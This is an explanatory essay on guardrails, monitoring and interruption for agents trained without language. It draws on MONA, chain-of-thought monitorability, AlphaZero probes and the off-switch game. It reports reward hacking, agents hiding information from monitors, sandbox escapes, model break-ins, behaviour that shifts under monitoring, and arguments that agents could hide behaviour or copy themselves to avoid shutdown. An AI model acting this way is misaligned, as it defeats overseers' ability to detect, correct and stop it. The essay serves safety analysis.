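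When the rewards double, the robot still keeps its average cost within the limit, but it goes right up to that limit because taking the fast route on every fifth trip earns more reward. Many training algorithms enforce such a limit by raising a penalty when the average cost is above it and lowering the penalty when the cost is below it, so the agent may exceed the limit while it is learning.

The third limit excludes nothing here despite sounding strict, because a collision is never the most likely outcome. A standard JEPA predicts a single future, so a hard guardrail on its predictions could fail in the same way. LeCun proposes in his slides a model that represents several possible futures, with a planner that uses either the average or the worst case.

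Planning for the worst case is the safest of the four, but it can make the robot useless. Somebody could step out of any door, so planning for that would rule out every route, including the detour. The designer then has to decide which possibilities to ignore. The robot also needs something to do when no plan passes. Stopping is the obvious choice, unless the robot would block a fire exit.

### A checker outside the agent

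Designers can also put the limit in a separate program that checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate such a program, called a shield, automatically. Engineers supply a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. They also supply a simplified model of the environment that shows where each action could lead. The shield blocks any action that might leave the agent unable to keep the rule.

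Suppose a robot on a grid must never hit a wall. It moves up to three squares per step and can slow down by only one square per step. It is now moving two squares per step, with five free squares ahead. If it speeds up to three, it will have two squares left. It can then slow only to two, which uses up both. It must still move one more square before it can stop, so it hits the wall on the third step. A checker that looks only one step ahead would allow the robot to speed up, but a shield would block it.

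The shield depends on the agent's observations and actions but not on its inner workings, so it can constrain a network that nobody understands or that keeps changing. This makes it one of the few safety measures that suit Oak Lab's plans. A shield that made the delivery robot stop a metre short of anyone in its way would work the same on day 30 as on day 0, whatever the robot had learned about nurses. The reflex that cuts power to Keen's joystick motors is a very simple example of the same idea.

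Somebody has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. The paper describes this as the method's main downside but an unavoidable one, since nobody can enforce a rule without some idea of what would break it. If the floor is wet and the robot slows down less than the model assumes, the shield may act too late. The shield also has to detect people to keep the robot a metre away from them, probably with a learned vision system that makes its own mistakes.

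A shield also doesn't prevent harms that its rule leaves out. Similarly, the hand-written rule about passing in the Go experiments did nothing against the ring attack.

In most of the paper's experiments, the shield improved learning as well as safety, presumably because the agent wasted less time on failures. But an agent that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks, so removing it later could be dangerous.

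### Why cooling a data centre was manageable

The best-known industrial system with layered limits of this kind cools Google's data centres. According to DeepMind's August 2018 announcement, the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picked the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting safety constraints. This design is fairly close to the kind of planner that LeCun proposes.

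The planner's constraints were the first of several safeguards. The system estimated its confidence in each action and discarded low-confidence actions. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against the operators' limits before applying them. Operators could take back control at any time, and conventional rules took over if the AI system failed. Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment could have handled, giving up some possible energy savings.

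Phaidra's agents work through a plant's existing control system, so operators can keep the old limits and alarms in place underneath.

Cooling suits these methods unusually well. The main harm is overheating, which a thermometer can measure. Temperatures change slowly enough for a controller that acts every five minutes, and operators often have time to step in. The agent only chooses settings for pumps, fans and chillers. If something goes wrong, an older controller that engineers already trust can take over.

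A robot in a hospital corridor has few of these advantages. It may have half a second to react, the people around it are hard to predict, and no older controller can deliver medicine. The record in cooling is good evidence that learned controllers can work safely within well-understood limits, but it gives little evidence about agents that work where nobody knows what the limits should be.

### Rewarding one step at a time

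A constraint or a shield requires somebody to name the harm in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that can prevent some tricks that nobody has thought of. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximise only the immediate reward for each action, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

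immediate reward + approval

In the room heater example, an agent trained only on the next reward left the heater off, because that scored −3 and heating scored −4. Suppose an engineer adds 2 points of approval for heating a room that is below 20°C. Heating now scores −2, so the agent turns the heater on. The agent still considers only the next reward, but that reward now reflects the engineer's judgment about later effects.

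Suppose the controller could also spend a step recalibrating the thermometer so that it always reads 20°C. The room cools during that step, which scores −3, but every later reward is 0. An agent trained on the discounted return would recalibrate, since −3 is better than the −7.51 it gets for three steps of heating. An agent trained with MONA compares −3 for recalibrating with −2 for heating, and heats the room. This works even if the engineer didn't foresee the trick, as long as they don't approve it.

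Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three experiments. In the first, an LLM wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code failed a separate set of good tests. MONA produced a lower reward and better code. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that it had room to improve.

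In the second, an LLM summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

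The third experiment is the most relevant to agent-first systems because it did not involve an LLM. An agent on a small grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With MONA, the agent pushed in only one box, as the designers intended.

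The researchers also added random errors to the overseer's approval in the grid experiment. The agent then had to look further ahead to do the task well, which also made it more likely to cheat. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which the agent did the task well without cheating.

MONA depends on the overseer judging a plan before knowing how it turns out. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The trained model learned to pass hidden information to that copy, and the cheating returned. The need to judge plans in advance makes MONA awkward for Ineffable and Oak Lab, which want agents to learn from consequences.

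The method also doesn't prevent tricks that increase reward within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer if this raises the overseer's approval of the current step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

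MONA could make an agent much less capable. Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They propose the method for future agents whose strategies people can't evaluate, and don't recommend it for today's systems, for which they consider monitoring and detection sufficient. Ineffable wants to build such a future agent, but accepting MONA's limits would defeat much of the purpose of building it.

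Short planning horizons may limit robots less than other agents, because tasks such as picking up a cup don't require new strategies. V-JEPA 2-AC already does something similar when it plans one step ahead towards photographs that people have chosen. People do the longer-term planning by choosing the photographs, and the planner's objective doesn't reward setting up a trick several steps in advance.

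### Who writes the guardrails?

LeCun's 2022 paper describes costs in more detail than AMI's website does. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* summarises the built-in part, the "intrinsic cost", as a measure of immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of fixed behavioural rules. A trained critic forecasts later costs, so even LeCun's design relies on learned judgement for anything beyond the planning horizon.

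Byrnes critiqued this proposal in detail in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, two years before the objection to Silver and Sutton. The critique quotes LeCun's requirement that neither learning nor outside modification be able to change the intrinsic cost, so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. But LeCun's paper also allows the configurator, the module that adapts the others to each task, to adjust this cost. Unless designers exempt the guardrails from this adjustment, the agent could learn to turn them down. Engineers also couldn't correct a guardrail that was really closed to outside modification.

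Byrnes's first objection is that some of the proposed costs give the agent reasons to resist people. LeCun's paper suggests costs that work like hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot with a cost for a low battery has a reason to make sure it can always recharge, and to resist anyone who might prevent it. Byrnes thinks leaving out such costs wouldn't be enough, because an agent with a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also has reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

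The second objection concerns the parts of the cost function that are supposed to make the agent kind. LeCun's paper mentions taking pleasure in people's joy and finding their pain unpleasant, but doesn't explain how to compute either. Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anybody nearby is joyful or in pain, a network would learn to predict the ratings, and engineers would freeze the network and build it into the cost function. An agent could then get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them morphine and heroin until they praised it. Freezing the network protects it from tampering but also preserves any mistakes that a planner might exploit.

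Byrnes admits that this is his reconstruction, and LeCun may have had something better in mind. But LeCun's slides list learning the cost module as an unsolved problem, so he and Byrnes agree that nobody has written these costs yet. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might help.

They disagree about how to find the costs. In his slides, LeCun proposes trial and error in sandboxes (closed-off test environments) and compares writing objectives to making laws. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. This doesn't answer Byrnes's first objection, which requires only a low battery and an agent that can plan around people. The comparison with laws is also flawed. Legislators can close a loophole after somebody has used it, but a planner might search through thousands of plans for loopholes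 before every action, and some harms can't be undone.

Trial and error seems adequate for existing systems. V-JEPA 2-AC does not represent the possibility that people could switch it off. Byrnes's argument applies to planners that understand people and can plan far ahead. AMI hopes to build something closer to such a planner, and the company would need better guardrails before it succeeded.

In recent remarks, LeCun has treated safety mainly as an engineering problem. In a Fortune interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about a string of incidents in which AI agents had got out of control. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. He said the agents had done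 what people asked, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul on 12 October, he again said that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026).

LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented some of these incidents, but that doesn't show that AMI's guardrails will be better designed. Like a guardrail cost, a sandbox is a limit that engineers write in advance. These sandboxes failed because the engineers had missed a way out, and a guardrail cost can fail for the same reason. If the agents did exactly what people asked, the incidents also show how much harm a system can do while pursuing an ordinary task, which is closer to Byrnes's view than to LeCun's.

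### Which harms can be written as a cost

Guardrails work best against harms that a sensor can measure and engineers can predict. They can limit the temperature of a server room, the force of a robot arm or the speed of a vehicle near a wall. Some limits don't need a prediction. A program can refuse any payment above £100 or block every network connection that isn't on an approved list, as long as the agent has no other way to pay or connect.

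Collisions with people are harder to exclude because, although the rule is easy to write, the system has to recognise a person under a blanket or behind a trolley and predict where they will go. A guardrail can make such accidents much rarer, and engineers can add a margin for error, but calling the system "safe by construction" would be an exaggeration.

Nobody yet knows how to write a reliable cost function for deception, manipulation or making people dependent on a machine. These harms depend on what people believe and want, and on what they would have chosen otherwise. A network could learn to score them from examples, but a planner could exploit its mistakes. A general instruction to avoid harm is also hard to specify, since the designer would have to define harm in situations nobody has imagined.

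If designers can't write a cost function that penalizes manipulation, they can sometimes remove the agent's means of manipulating people. For example, they can build a delivery robot that doesn't speak, which makes it a little less useful but removes most of its opportunities to manipulate anyone. This wouldn't work for AMI's smart glasses, which have to give the wearer advice to be of any use.

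## Reading an agent's plans and interrupting it

Guardrails cover only the harms that designers foresee. People could catch some of the others if they could read an agent's plan before it acts and stop the agent when the plan looks bad. Overseers of LLMs already do something similar by reading the chain of thought. An agent that has never learned from text doesn't write a chain of thought, so its overseers need other evidence of what it plans to do.

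### A shrinking advantage for LLMs

An LLM agent that is about to cheat on a task sometimes writes down that it intends to. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity for safety, because overseers can look for the intention as well as the act. They also warn that overseers will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

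The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has measured how fragile this monitoring is. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning, so that they can stop an agent before it causes harm. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

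凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the same test could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave topics out without being told to.

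In another test, the monitor saw only the model's actions, which is closer to monitoring an agent without language. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

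OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and further RL training can make them better at controlling what they write. This may happen even if OpenAI does not intend it. According to Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was not deliberate.

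Chain of thought is still useful today. A model that can silently do mathematics that would take a person 40 minutes probably still has to write a good deal down during a task that would take a person several days. Supporters of agent-first systems could reply that LLMs will eventually lose their readable chain of thought anyway, and they may be right.

### What overseers can read instead

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Under this definition, the evidence doesn't have to be in language, and agent-first systems provide some evidence that is not available from LLMs.

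| Evidence | What it contains | Where it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search record | The action sequences the agent compared, with their scores | AlphaZero, MuZero, V-JEPA 2-AC | Too long to read in full |
| Value estimate | A forecast of future reward | AlphaZero, MuZero, Dreamer 4 | Gives no reasons and can be wrong |
| Predicted states | What the agent expects to happen | Dreamer 4 as video, MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC as lists of numbers | The lists mean nothing to a person without a decoder |
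| Internal activity | The output of every unit in the network | All of them | Needs a tool to interpret it |

AlphaZero examines 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million a minute. A program can condense these into the line of play that the search visited most, but this leaves out most of what the agent considered. LLM agents have a similar problem. Mills cites a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without the help of more AI.

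A value estimate is easy to read, but an alarm triggered by a sudden fall in it can go off too late. In the ring attack, KataGo's estimate often stayed high until one move before the capture.

The search record has one advantage over an LLM's chain of thought, which can leave out the true reason for an action. The record comes from the calculation that chose the action, so if AlphaZero chooses a move for its high visit count, that count appears in the record. However, the record doesn't show why the network gave a position a high value, which is often what an overseer wants to know.

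### A record and an explanation

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a chess position that shows the difference. AlphaZero moves its bishop to g5, Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. A grandmaster who looked at the position chose to move the bishop directly to e3.

The search record lists the bishop's detour, but a reader could easily take it for a wasted move. It helps White because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker. In one line of the search, White later gives up the queen, which works only with the pawn on h6 and would lose the game if the pawn were still on its original square. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

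A good explanation of the detour should also let someone predict when AlphaZero will provoke a pawn move in other positions and when it won't. Whether people can understand the detour that well depends partly on whether the network uses any ideas that people also use.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never studied a human game, so its network could have organised chess in a way no person would recognise. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this with probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They defined a concept as anything a program can calculate from a chess position. Some are simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They took others, such as king safety and mobility, from the evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish, and wrote another 116 themselves.

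They took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the network's activity at each of its 20 main layers, which is 16,384 numbers per layer. For each concept and layer they trained a probe of the form

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + b

where the z are the activity and the w and b are weights that the probe learns. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, so that the probe had to rely on a few units. For concepts with a range of values, they scored each probe on 30,000 new positions with

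r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average).

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 100 and the probe gives 20, r² is 0.8. A probe can succeed because the concept is already obvious from the board, so McGrath and colleagues trained other probes on the raw board for comparison. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the method couldn't find a concept where there was none.

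The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's activity than from the board. The network had therefore computed something close to those concepts, although the match was generally incomplete. Early in training, the number and strength of the pieces best predicted AlphaZero's value estimate, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

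This is encouraging because a system trained without human data can still learn some concepts that people understand. But AlphaZero probably learned about king safety because it helps to win chess games. There is no similar reason for a delivery robot to learn to represent whether a patient is frightened, unless the patient's fear affects its reward. The study also measured only correlation, so a probe could have found a concept that the network computes but doesn't use to choose its moves.

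### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that people already had names for. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people might not have, by finding directions in the network's activity that separate the sequence of moves AlphaZero chooses from the worse ones in its search. They kept the directions that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped teach another AI agent to choose the same moves.

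Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and afterwards they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
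| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four grandmasters improved, but one of them by only one puzzle. The experiment had no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of them. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

Before the training, one grandmaster gave the same answer as AlphaZero to a puzzle, but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same theme because the move seemed to let Black keep a pawn's worth of extra material. AlphaZero gave more weight to space and to Black's badly placed rook. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players rely on general rules about what matters in a position, and that AlphaZero applies such rules more flexibly.

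The total after training may be the most important figure for oversight, because some of the best players in the world still predicted fewer than half of AlphaZero's moves after studying its calculations. The researchers had chosen unusually difficult positions, so this understates how well grandmasters could predict its moves in an ordinary game, but unusual decisions are the ones an overseer most needs to understand.

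### Plans inside the network

Experiments on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, suggest that the search record doesn't contain all of an agent's planning, which makes the record less useful. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network with the search switched off, using puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead.

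To find where the network stored information about later moves, the researchers changed a puzzle slightly so that the best move no longer worked. They then copied small parts of the network's activity from the changed puzzle into the original one. Copying a part that matters makes the network less likely to choose the right move. The activity for the square where a piece would land later in the solution had an unusually large effect. Cutting a single connection that carried information between the squares of future and present moves also had a large effect. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

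Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. An overseer who reads only the search record therefore misses some planning that happens inside the network each time it evaluates a position.

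*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in some puzzles, the solution appears partway through Leela's network but has disappeared by the final output. The look-ahead still works, but a learned tendency to favor moves that are usually good overrides it. An overseer could therefore correctly describe a plan found in the middle of such a network and still be wrong about what the agent would do.

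The experiment closest to editing a plan used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained without a world model or a search procedure.

For each square, their probes estimated the direction in which the agent would later move onto it and the direction in which it would push a box off it. The estimates form a map of arrows showing the intended route. By following the plan as it formed, the researchers found that the agent works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. They then altered the agent's internal activity to change the arrows, and its behaviour changed. This shows that the agent was using the plan, which probes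 alone can't establish.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a related behavior in a similar network. At the start of a level, the agent often walks back and forth, even though every step reduces its reward. It does this less if it gets extra computing steps before its first move. The agent is probably using the time to plan, but somebody watching only its actions might think it was confused.

### From a game board to a hospital

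These results depend on several convenient features of board games. Stockfish can quickly calculate king safety for 100,000 positions, but no program can label 100,000 hospital scenes by whether a patient could step aside. People would have to label them and would disagree about some. Engineers would also need examples of the plans that worry them most. To train a probe for "wait until the nurse has left, then push past the patient", they would have to stage such plans or hope that the robot had made some.

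Every Sokoban plan can be drawn as arrows on a map because it consists of moves between squares. The delivery robot's route might be drawn the same way, which would be useful to a nurse. A plan by Ineffable's superlearner to run an experiment or change a company's prices has no such natural format, so researchers would first have to discover the plan's parts.

Probes also go out of date. McGrath and colleagues trained new probes for every saved version of AlphaZero they examined. Engineers would need to do the same for an agent that keeps learning, or at least check regularly that the old probes still work.

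Finally, nobody penalised Leela or the Sokoban agent for what the probes found, so neither had an incentive to hide its plans. The evidence from games shows that people can read parts of a plan when they know what to look for and the agent has no such incentive. This justifies building such tools for robots, but not relying on them alone.

### What an agent learns from being stopped

When an overseer sees a bad plan, the next step is to interrupt it. An agent that is still learning also learns from the interruption, and under some learning rules it learns to avoid the overseer.

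Suppose the delivery robot can go through a ward or take a longer route that is worth 7 points. Once it is in the ward, carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2. A nurse interrupts it on half of its trips through the ward and makes it stop. The robot has to estimate what entering the ward is worth. Two standard learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both move this estimate towards the next reward plus a value for what comes afterwards, but they calculate that value differently:

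Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

To keep the example simple, let γ be 1 and let entering the ward earn no reward in itself. Under Q-learning, the best next action is always to carry on, even on trips when the nurse prevents it. The estimate settles at 10, and the robot keeps using the ward. Under Sarsa, the robot carries on half the time and stops half the time, so the estimate settles at

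0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

This is less than 7, so the robot starts taking the longer route. It has learned to avoid a place where people interrupt it, even though it has no concept of a nurse or an off switch.

Researchers call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't bias what it learns in this way. Q-learning already has this property, as long as the robot finishes enough of its trips to learn their value. Engineers can give Sarsa the same property with a small change, by making it use the action the robot would have taken if nobody had stepped in. PPO, the algorithm behind the robot ant and the CoinRun agent, normally learns from what happened after its own actions, so engineers would have to handle interruptions separately.

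Because of this property, the Q-learning robot would not learn from being stopped, even if the nurse stopped it because it was frightening people. It would return to the ward the next day. The designers would have to change the reward to discourage it from frightening people.

It also doesn't carry over automatically to agents that plan. A world model trained on the same trips would learn that the robot stops in the ward half the time. A planner using that model would calculate the same 6 points as Sarsa and choose the longer route. Designers could train the model to predict what would happen without interruptions, but its predictions about the people around the robot would be wrong by design, which could itself be dangerous.

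### An agent with a reason to defer

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to seek people's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot can switch itself off, act without giving the person a chance to stop it, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

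Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so deferring is worth 0.6. The off switch is valuable to this robot because it prevents the robot's own mistakes.

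If the person judges wrongly at a rate e, they sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × e × (−1) = 0.6 − e.

The robot prefers to defer as long as e is below 0.4. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p − e, so deferring is better than acting only if e is below 1 − p. With a person who is wrong 10% of the time, the choices are:

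| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | Defers |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.70 | Defers |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | Either |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 | Acts |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.89 | Acts |

In the last two rows, the robot bypasses the person because it calculates that doing so is better for them. This is fine if its confidence is justified, but if the confidence comes from a flawed idea of what people want, the off switch stops working when they need it.

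The robot has more reason to defer when a bad action would do more harm. If a bad action loses 10 instead of 1, the robot that is 95% confident expects 0.45 from acting and about 0.81 from deferring, so it defers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice.

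An overseer who doesn't understand a plan will make more mistakes about it, which raises the error rate e. A grandmaster who vetoed every move they would not have played would have blocked more than half of AlphaZero's choices in the second set of puzzles. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers people and robots that don't have all the relevant information. For example, the nurse may reasonably but wrongly stop the robot because a screen still shows the corridor as closed, when the robot has information that cleaners have removed a chemical spill.

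The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. An ordinary RL agent is trained to maximise its reward instead. Suppose it gets 1 point for finishing a delivery, whether or not the delivery helps anyone. Acting without asking gets it 1 point, while deferring gets it 1 point only if the person gives permission. If that happens 60% of the time, deferring averages 0.6 points, so the agent has a reason to bypass the person every time. Ineffable, Oak Lab and AMI describe agents that maximise a reward or minimise a cost, so the argument for deferring doesn't apply to those agents unless the companies also build in uncertainty about what people want.

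### When the agent plans around the switch

Developers have so far managed without solving any of this. Byrnes calls their method "the usual agent debugging loop" in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. They train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For instance, they could fix the boat that spun in circles in CoastRunners by adding rewards for passing points along the course, or by removing the targets it kept hitting.

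Byrnes calls this a great approach for today and expects it to keep working for some time. He argues that it will fail once an agent is good enough at planning in the real world. A person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed plans around this by packing a lunch. Similarly, an agent that expects its programmers to turn it off if they see a certain behaviour can plan to hide the behaviour or copy itself to another computer first. Until then, the products would keep getting better and more profitable.

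The argument presupposes several abilities, and an agent that lacks any one of them can't plan around the switch.

| What the agent needs | An agent that lacks it |
|---|---|
| A goal that it can still advance after the time of the shutdown | The heating controller, which plans three steps ahead |
| A prediction that people may switch it off, and what would prompt them to | V-JEPA 2-AC, whose model covers a robot arm and the objects near it |
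| Actions that could prevent the shutdown or hide the reason for it | AlphaZero, which can only make legal moves |
| Enough skill to succeed without much practice | A robot that tries to block the door and alerts everybody |

An agent trained without human text would find the second ability harder to acquire than an LLM would, because LLMs have learned about off switches from many stories and manuals. The agent observes nothing after a shutdown, so its world model has nothing to learn from. If developers start each new version from random settings, that version also has no memory of what happened to the previous ones. An agent like Oak Lab's, which keeps its memory and learns continually, could learn from being paused and restarted, or from watching people switch off other machines.

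LLM agents already have some of these abilities. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. According to Mills, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was looking for the answers to a benchmark test. It got around a barrier during an ordinary task, though the barrier was not an off switch.

Byrnes expects the change from useful to dangerous to be fairly sudden. This is the least certain part of the argument, because the abilities in the table could arrive at different times. An agent that understood people's intentions before it could act on them skilfully would probably make clumsy attempts, and its developers would notice some of them. But if they only penalised those attempts, training could favour better hidden ones, and the next version might appear fixed. Developers who see an agent interfere with its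 own oversight should therefore find out why before they train another version.

They can also take away the third ability without understanding the agent. A hospital can fit the robot with a circuit breaker that its arms can't reach and its software can't control. An agent that trains entirely inside a simulation is even easier to stop, since its developers can freeze the simulation between two steps and none of the agent's actions can affect the computer it runs on. Stopping an agent gets harder once a company connects it to laboratories, customers or the internet, because the circuit breaker can't stop a copy running on somebody else's computer.

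## Testing agents that do not communicate in language

Stopping an agent in use is a last resort, so developers and governments try to find dangerous behaviour before release. Nearly all their tests are for LLMs. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research into more than 30 advanced systems, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology now goes well beyond PhD level, and that agents with search and coding tools can increasingly help with parts of biological design.

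These testers assume four things about a system: it reads instructions, answers questions, can use ordinary software such as a command line, and stays the same between the test and its release. An LLM agent can do the first three, and its developer can ensure the fourth by freezing the weights. AlphaZero meets only the fourth condition, and Oak Lab's agent would meet none. AMI wants robots that accept instructions like "clean my room", but a tester might not be able to ask such a robot why it did something.

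### A hacking test, step by step

One common test of dangerous abilities is capture-the-flag, in which a system must retrieve protected data, the flag, from a simulated computer network. In 2026 AISI ran this test 43 times on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, without the safeguards that normally limit hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, which was its usual practice at the time.

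| Step | With an LLM | With an agent trained only in its own simulated world |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task | Describe the flag in a few sentences | The agent can't read, so engineers have to write a reward for finding the flag |
| Provide tools | Give the model a command line | The agent has no action for typing, so engineers have to add one and train the agent to use it |
| Measure full ability | Switch off the safeguards | The agent may have none, and a failure may only mean that it needed more practice |
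| Repeat the test | Run the same model again | This works if the agent is frozen |
| Review the result | Read the transcript and question the model | Engineers have the agent's actions and internal numbers, but can't question it |

Suppose engineers connect an agent to a keyboard with 40 keys and don't retrain it. If it presses keys at random, its chance of typing a particular ten-character command is 1 in 40¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 quadrillion. It would score zero on a test that requires such commands, and the tester would learn nothing about the harm it could do in the kind of environment it was built for.

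Engineers could instead train the agent on the test, but this would measure how quickly it learns to hack. The result would be useful, though it would depend on how long they are willing to train the agent, and the training might produce an agent that can hack.

It makes more sense to test such an agent in its own field. If the agent designs drugs in a chemistry simulator, a tester could reverse the penalty for toxicity and count the poisons the agent finds. This test requires no language, but the tester would have to keep the results secret.

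Being unable to question an agent may matter less than it seems, because a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

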